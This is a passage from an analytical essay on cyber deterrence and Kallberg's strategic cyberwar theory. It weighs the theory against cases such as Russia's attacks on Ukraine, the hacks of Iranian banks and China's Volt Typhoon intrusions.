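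Soesanto found one hacking group that vanished entirely after exposure, the Chinese contractor Boyusec, which an anonymous website identified in 2017. This suggests that public attribution can occasionally end an operation, but it doesn't show that attribution deters the state behind it. He also knew of no case in which a cyber counterattack had ended hostilities.

He nevertheless thinks that deterrence might work if states became far more ruthless. He suggests, among other things, attacking civilian infrastructure in peacetime and running harassment campaigns against enemy hackers and their families. He expects many people to find this unlawful and morally despicable, but thinks it highly likely to break down the assumptions that hold governments back. It would greatly increase both the harm done by retaliation and the chance of it happening. However, he offers no case in which this approach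 has worked, and the targets could copy it. The United States would then have a great deal to lose, because its economy is heavily digitised and its officials are publicly identifiable.

Pijpers and Arnold are more hopeful, but they write that cyber activities in the two wars they examine, in Ukraine and Gaza, "do not illustrate deterrence". Non-state groups carried out more than 90 percent of the roughly 3,500 cyberattacks in Ukraine after the full-scale invasion, and such groups often care little about consequences that would worry a government. In Gaza, hackers contributed to cycles of retaliation, much as Kallberg and Burk would expect.

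Pijpers and Arnold's positive example is Iran's campaign against Albania, which hosted an Iranian opposition group. Iranian hackers attacked Albanian ministries and penetrated government systems. Albania broke off diplomatic relations, but in June 2023 its police raided the group's camp. Pijpers and Arnold treat the raid as a possible result of Iranian pressure. Even if it was, pushing a government to act is usually called compellence rather than deterrence, which means keeping it from acting. The case is also about using cyberattacks to influence a state, while Kallberg asks whether a state can prevent them, and on that question an Iranian success would count as a failure of Albanian deterrence.

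### Democracies and unclear thresholds

In *The Lawful Losers*, Eisenmann (2025) partly blames the defender's form of government for the difficulty of deterring cyberattacks. Eisenmann, a junior officer in Germany's cyber command writing in a personal capacity, examines the United States, Britain and Germany. All three have to be careful about attributing attacks, answer to legislatures or elected officials, and follow international humanitarian law. Germany's constitution requires strict parliamentary oversight of military operations, which is hard to combine with a quick and secret response. These constraints make retaliation less likely, and the milder sanctions that democracies often choose make it less harmful to the attacker.

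His comparison includes no authoritarian state, so it cannot show that democracy causes the difficulty. Authoritarian states suffer intrusions too, even from their allies. Soesanto mentions that suspected North Korean hackers targeted security researchers in China, North Korea's ally and economic lifeline.

Eisenmann recommends stronger defences and international norms, and keeping conventional military strikes available as retaliation. Such strikes would avoid some of the problems Kallberg raises, because a missile reveals no hacking tools and an enemy barracks does not disappear overnight as a server can. But they would suit only the gravest attacks. A spy agency would not believe that the United States would bomb it for reading diplomats' email, so the chance of retaliation for an intrusion like Solorigate would be practically zero. Stimson Center (2025) recommends measures a government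 could use more often, such as sanctions, indictments and lawful countermeasures, though Soesanto's evidence on sanctions is discouraging.

Writers also disagree about whether a state should say where its limits are. The Stimson Center wants governments to publish their views on when a cyber operation amounts to a use of force or an armed attack. Kallberg wrote in May 2021 that an adversary who cannot gauge the threshold will keep a safe distance from it. Pijpers and Arnold similarly think that uncertainty about an opponent's abilities can discourage large operations while smaller ones continue. NATO has said that a cyberattack could trigger its collective defence clause, but not how severe the attack would have to be. Eisenmann, however, argues that adversaries use this uncertainty to operate below that level.

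Solorigate supports Eisenmann on this point. Eisenmann says the United States had long been deliberately vague about its red lines, yet the intruders went ahead, and Kallberg himself took the scale of the intrusion as proof that nothing had deterred them. Kallberg could answer that earlier American reactions had already revealed the threshold, but he doesn't identify any that did.

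## Great-power conflict and the stability of institutions

In *Strategic Cyberwar Theory*, published in *The Cyber Defense Review*, Kallberg (2016) set out a theory of how to win a cyberwar. Kallberg argued that cyberattacks settle a conflict only if they destabilise the targeted state's institutions, and restated the theory in 2020 with few changes.

### What makes a cyberwar decisive

Kallberg calls an outcome decisive when the targeted society changes its policy and submits, partly or fully, to the attacker's will. He thinks most cyberattacks cannot achieve this because attackers strike wherever they find a way in. They damage some networks, the society carries on, and the result is a stalemate or a tit-for-tat game. Disabling the enemy's armed forces would probably bring only a temporary gain, since the defenders would fix their software, so an attacker seeking a decisive outcome would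 have to target the society itself.

Kallberg compares a state to a parking garage built on concrete pillars. The garage can bear a force spread evenly over the whole building, but it collapses if the same force is concentrated on one or two pillars.

Sceptics at the time mostly saw cyberattacks as support for conventional forces. Martin Libicki, one of the best known, wrote that an attack on the American military could at worst return it to how it worked before it had networks. Kallberg replied that Libicki was imagining one military attacking another, and that a totalitarian state might not restrict itself to military targets. The political scientist Erik Gartzke had a similar doubt, and thought cyberwar unlikely to be the "final arbiter" between states. *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (2018) quotes him but adds that almost no capability would pass that test.

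Kallberg takes his pillars from Dwight Waldo, an American political scientist who studied what keeps governments stable. Waldo named five factors:

| Factor | Meaning | What Kallberg expects if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | The government has a legal right to rule and can deliver a good society, or at least an acceptable one | People conclude that their leaders cannot govern |
| Authority | The government can put its policies into effect | Nobody is accountable, and disorder follows |
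| Knowledge | The bureaucracy can organise and use what it knows | The government looks incompetent |
| Control | Leaders can direct and coordinate the bureaucracy | Corruption, favouritism and theft spread |
| Confidence | People trust the government to provide for them in future | People fear what is coming |

Waldo asked how to keep a government standing, and Kallberg uses his work to ask how to topple one. Kallberg is inconsistent about how many of the five factors have to fail. In 2016 he wrote that eliminating one or all of them would collapse or seriously damage the state. In 2020 he wrote that removing any one would bring down the others, but also that damage to several could end a regime. He offers no way to measure the factors or predict how much damage a particular state can take. If a state survives an attack, he can always say the attack was too weak, which makes the theory hard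 to refute.

### Why slow attacks fail

Kallberg wants the campaign to be quick, so that it shocks the society before anyone can adapt. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a state can repair 8 units of damage a day and its government is in danger whenever the damage exceeds 50. If an attacker does 10 units of damage a day for ten days, only 20 remain at the end, because the state has repaired the other 80. If the attacker does all 100 at once, the damage is twice that threshold. A slower campaign also gives the defenders time to learn from the first attacks and limit the damage from later ones.

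Speed does not keep the state past that point, however. In the example, repairs bring the damage back below 50 after seven days, so somebody inside the country, such as an opposition movement or a disloyal army, would have to bring down the government within that week. Kallberg counts on popular anger to do this but says little about how angry people would organise.

Kallberg believes that likely adversaries are slow to patch because their agencies wait for orders and do not coordinate with each other. If so, a slower campaign might also work against them. Speed would matter most against well-run Western states, but he considers those states poor targets for the theory.

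Kallberg did not think any state could do all this yet. In 2016 he criticised other strategists for ignoring the decisive capabilities that might exist in 30 to 40 years, or roughly between 2046 and 2056. A failed campaign in the 2020s therefore cannot refute his forecast, though it can test his assumptions about how societies react.

### Democracies and authoritarian states

Kallberg expects the theory to work best against theocracies, other authoritarian regimes and dysfunctional new democracies, because he thinks they all have weak institutions. An authoritarian government stays in power by suppressing what its people want. If an attack disables the means of repression, people can act on their anger. Citizens of a stable democracy accept their institutions and have less reason to turn on them during a crisis.

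In *Why Iran should avoid a major cyber war* (C4ISRNET, 2020), he applied this argument to Iran. Iran's armed forces also control crowds and suppress dissent, so a loss of military command would weaken the regime's hold on the population. He concluded that Iran had no logical reason to start a major cyberwar, since it would be risking the regime to do some damage abroad. He expected small, uncoordinated attacks instead, partly to supply "victories" for propaganda.

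He made a similar argument about China, where the shock would be a conventional defeat. In *If China loses a future war, entropy could be imminent*, Kallberg (2020) wrote that a crushing loss might end Communist Party rule and even break up the country. He wrote that an American president who lost a war would take the blame but still get a presidential library, and that "there is no revolution."

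Argentina's history fits this contrast quite well. Its military government fell after losing the Falklands War in 1982. In December 2001 the country, by then a democracy, froze bank deposits, defaulted on its debt and went through five presidents in about two weeks, yet its constitutional order survived. But Saddam Hussein lost Kuwait in 1991, faced large uprisings and remained in power for another twelve years, because he still had loyal troops willing to kill the rebels.

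Researchers who study digital repression give Kallberg partial support. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Strong Yet Brittle* (2020) argues that authoritarian governments depend on controlling dissent and producing good results, and that having more of one reduces their need for the other. A cyberattack that hurt both would be dangerous for them. But a regime with a failing economy can still rely on control. According to the Israeli research institute INSS (2024), Iran's leaders worry that cyberspace empowers the opposition, but controlling cyberspace has also helped them suppress protests and stay in power.

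Kallberg's example of a resilient democracy is India. In *Assessing India's Cyber Resilience*, Kallberg (2016) conceded that the government's cyber defence had problems, but argued that India could withstand a strategic cyberwar better than several of its potential adversaries because its people accept its constitution and the way their society works. *Cyber Capabilities and National Power*, by the London think tank IISS, ranks India as only a third-tier cyber power. The two judgements are compatible because IISS assessed what India can do in cyberspace, while Kallberg considered whether the state would hold together after a successful attack. No attack has yet tested Kallberg's argument.

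### When an attack unites people

In *Staring Down the Digital Fulda Gap*, Kallberg (2021) later gave a reason to doubt that attacks turn people against their government. He pointed out that the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940, hardened resistance to the Nazis, and that Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 united Americans. He warned that a large attack on civilian infrastructure might do the same.

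Dictatorships can also survive heavy attacks on their civilians. Allied bombing killed several hundred thousand German civilians, many times more than died in the Blitz, and no uprising against Hitler followed. This makes it harder to reconcile the three examples with Kallberg's theory on the grounds that all were attacks on democracies. Kallberg has some doubts about democracies too. New Yorkers helped each other during the 2003 blackout, but he wonders whether people who depend on their phones would stay as calm today.

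A better explanation may be that the two texts describe different kinds of damage. Bombing caused hardship but left the police and the army able to govern. In strategic cyberwar theory, an attack is meant to break the government's ability to rule. This explanation works for authority and control, which an attacker could weaken without first changing public opinion. It works less well for legitimacy and confidence, because an attack on these succeeds only if suffering citizens blame their own government.

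Whom people blame probably depends on what they believe happened. If salaries don't arrive and nobody knows why, people may suspect incompetence or theft. If foreign aircraft are overhead at the time, they are more likely to blame the country that sent them. The large, sudden campaign that Kallberg recommends would be hard to mistake for incompetence.

### Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine

Sherman (2025) recalls in *Unpacking Russia's cyber nesting doll* that many Western observers expected all-out cyberattacks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A Carnegie Endowment assessment found that Russia's disruptive and destructive attacks may have helped modestly with the initial invasion but did negligible damage afterwards. The disruption of Viasat modems plausibly interfered with communications at the front, though nobody has confirmed this.

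Russia then aimed fewer of its attacks at the military and more at public services and energy companies. Wilde calls this a countervalue approach, meant to erode political and popular will. This is the closest Russia has come to attacking the factors on Waldo's list. In December 2024 an attack took down the Ukrainian justice ministry's registers, including those of births, marriages and deaths. Officials needed weeks to restore them, but the state kept working. Estonia's information system authority, RIA, reports in *War in Ukraine's cyberspace* that years of attacks have hardened Ukraine's defenders and that 2025 was the first year of the full-scale war without a cyberattack of major societal impact. RIA cautions against drawing far-reaching conclusions from one good year.

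This looks like the stalemate Kallberg predicted for scattered attacks on a society that has time to adapt. It is less clear that he would have predicted it for Ukraine, because in 2021 a critic could reasonably have called the country a dysfunctional new democracy, which would have put it on Kallberg's list of fragile states. If analysts learn that a country's institutions are strong only by watching them survive, the theory can explain the outcome only afterwards.

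The war in Ukraine is an imperfect test because Russia used missiles and ground troops alongside cyberattacks, foreign governments and companies helped with the defence, and no sudden, coordinated campaign against Ukrainian institutions took place. Kerr (2023), in *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine*, considers several possible reasons why the war differed from expectations, and these reasons suggest different lessons.

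Kallberg's own explanation is that Russia held back. A month into the war, Kallberg (2022) argued in *Russia Won't Play the Cyber Card, Yet* that Moscow would not use up and reveal its best cyber tools in Ukraine, but would save them for a conflict in which they could bring a real gain. This is nearly impossible to check from outside, since a state hiding a powerful arsenal behaves the same way as a state without one.

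### The attacks on Iranian finance

Iran should be an easier case for the theory, because Kallberg repeatedly names it as a regime close to collapse. On 17 June 2025, during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, a hacking group called Predatory Sparrow said it had destroyed data at Bank Sepah, a state-owned bank that it accused of financing Iran's military. Customers reported trouble accessing their money. The next day the group attacked Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that the hackers had sent more than $90 million to addresses containing insults against the Revolutionary Guards. The hackers almost certainly could not recover the money, so they had in effect destroyed it to make a political point.

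The attacks disrupted payments and embarrassed the government, but no revolt followed, and the regime was still in place when the war ended a week later. As a crude defence, the government cut most of the country off from the global internet that same week, citing cyberattacks among its reasons. The Middle East Institute's *Digital Frontlines* describes digital repression at home as part of how Iran fought the war, although its cyber defences remained critically weak. Kallberg had argued that India could be resilient without strong cyber defences. Iran appears to have been resilient in the same way for a few weeks, presumably more through force than through consent.

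The case counts only slightly against the theory. Two financial institutions are a small part of a state, and the attackers may never have intended to topple the government. Israel was also bombing Iran, which could have frightened people off the streets or turned their anger toward a foreign enemy. The internet shutdown makes it hard to know what Iranians thought about their banks.

A larger combination of attacks followed in 2026. According to The Soufan Center (2026), cyber operations disabled mobile towers near important government institutions when the United States and Israel began their air campaign on 28 February. Somebody also used a hacked prayer app with millions of users to stir up Iranians against the regime, "seemingly to no great effect". Rasanah's *The Impact of the Iran Israel Cyberwar on Regional Security* (2026) argues that such operations now also aim to undermine a state's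 capacity to function in a crisis. Kallberg had proposed something close to this ten years earlier, but it is much easier to establish that operations have this aim than that they achieve it.

Kallberg does not discuss the harm that attacks like those of 2026 may also do to a regime's opponents. The Strategist's *Beyond bombs* observes that authoritarian regimes use messaging platforms, payment systems and cloud services for repression, while citizens use the same systems to organise. Taking these systems down deprives the police of information, but may also leave protesters unable to find each other.

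### The Digital Fulda Gap

The attacks on Ukrainian energy companies and Iranian banks hit what Western governments call critical infrastructure. Kallberg argued in his 2021 paper that American planners had become fixated on such infrastructure. The paper takes its title from the Fulda Gap, a corridor of open country on the old border between East and West Germany where NATO expected the main Soviet attack. American officers studied the Gap in great detail, and even estimated how many Soviet tanks they would destroy for each helicopter lost. The Warsaw Pact's plans, which became accessible after the Cold War, included Fulda as one of five thrusts. In the 1979 plans, the main attack was further north and was meant to stop British and American reinforcements from landing.

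Kallberg gives several reasons for the modern fixation. Homeland security agencies need a serious domestic threat to justify their cyber work, and the armed forces need a target that the public can picture. After two decades of spending, the sunk cost fallacy makes officials reluctant to reconsider the problem. The definition of infrastructure has also grown. In 1983 the Congressional Budget Office mostly meant facilities such as highways, airports and waterworks. By 2021 the government counted 16 sectors, and Kallberg complained that the term covered everything down to the lights at ballparks.

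These reasons explain why officials might keep believing the assumption if it were false, but they do not show that it is false. Kallberg says at the start that he is asking how planners arrived at the assumption, not whether it is correct. By the end he argues that it is probably wrong, on the separate ground that an adversary has too few skilled teams to attack all 16 sectors and would use those it has to support its military operations. That argument is stronger, although an adversary would not need to attack all 16. The argument would also lose force if software could find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically, as he forecasts, because the number of human teams would then matter less.

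The comparison with Fulda also has a flaw. In Kallberg's account, NATO's mistake was to concentrate on too narrow a place, but a definition that includes ballpark lights is too broad to help defenders decide where to concentrate.

### Display, harassment or training

Kallberg sees little strategic gain in attacks on infrastructure, but he offers reasons why Iran and Russia carry them out anyway. He suggests that Iran does it partly for show. In 2013 Iranian hackers broke into the control system of a small dam in Rye Brook, New York, and did little damage. The FBI, the Justice Department and several other agencies got involved, and the story made national news. Iran could then tell its people that it had shaken the Americans. He thinks Russian leaders under sanctions may attack out of frustration, because it is an easy way to pick a fight. Any authoritarian state might also use American networks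 as a training ground.

The account of Iran has held up fairly well. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* also finds that Iran highly values the symbolism of cyber operations. In 2026, after loud threats, an Iran-linked group wiped devices at a medical equipment company in Michigan and broke into the personal email of the FBI director. In CEPA's *Cyber Warfare 101*, Kallberg called both attacks unsophisticated and argued that Iran had thrown away the power that comes from uncertainty about what it could do. But Iran also has a motive to hide its role, which is hard to do while boasting about an attack. *Forecasting Iranian Government Responses to Cyberattacks* notes that cyberattacks let Iran retaliate while obscuring the source, which helps it avoid escalation.

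Kallberg's account of Russia looks weaker. In *After the war in Ukraine*, Kallberg (2023) expected Moscow to let criminal gangs attack the West in revenge once the war had ended. But the Atlantic Council's *Dispatches from the front lines of Russia-linked cyberattacks on Europe* quotes Sweden's civil defence minister, Carl-Oskar Bohlin, as saying while the war was still going on that groups which once only overloaded websites were now attempting destructive attacks. Sweden attributed a 2025 attack on a heating plant to a group with links to Russian intelligence, and Bohlin compared it to an attack on Poland's power grid that December. Anger could still be the motive, but attacks on heat and power could also serve as rehearsals for a larger conflict.

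### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023, Microsoft exposed a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers that it named Volt Typhoon. Microsoft assessed with moderate confidence that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis, according to a statement quoted in The Daily Signal's *China's Latest Cyberattack Is an Active Threat to Critical US Infrastructure*. American agencies later warned that the hackers might be positioning themselves for disruptive attacks, in a joint alert published by CISA as *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*.

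None of Kallberg's three motives fits these intrusions well. Display needs an audience, but the intruders tried to stay hidden. Harassment has to cause harm, but they had broken nothing. Training is possible, but would not require keeping access for so long. Preparation for a conflict is the most plausible reading, and the way China organised its military supports it. Chen (2022) told a congressional commission that China's Strategic Support Force had the mandate and the capabilities to degrade an adversary's critical infrastructure for broader political ends. China dissolved that force in 2024 and divided its work among successors.

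Kallberg can still defend part of his position, because he never ruled out infrastructure attacks that serve a military purpose. In his 2022 essay on Russia, he expected Moscow to attack railways, ports and power supplies in a war with NATO to delay American troops by about seven days. Cutting communications with Asia during a war over Taiwan would serve a similar purpose.

But *China-Linked Cyber Operations Targeting US Critical Infrastructure* finds that Volt Typhoon and other Chinese groups have broken into energy, water, transport and communications systems, and concludes that they are preparing to disrupt services that civilians depend on. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) likewise expects China to target both military assets and critical infrastructure in a crisis or war. China may be planning to cause the kind of civilian hardship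 that Kallberg thinks would only unite Americans. Even if he is right that this would be a mistake, the United States would still have to defend against it.

Volt Typhoon does not prove that infrastructure would be China's main target. NATO was right to defend the Fulda Gap, because the Soviet 8th Guards Army stood opposite it, but Kallberg argues that NATO was wrong to treat that one line of attack as decisive. Similarly, finding Chinese hackers in American water and power companies does not show what else China has planned.
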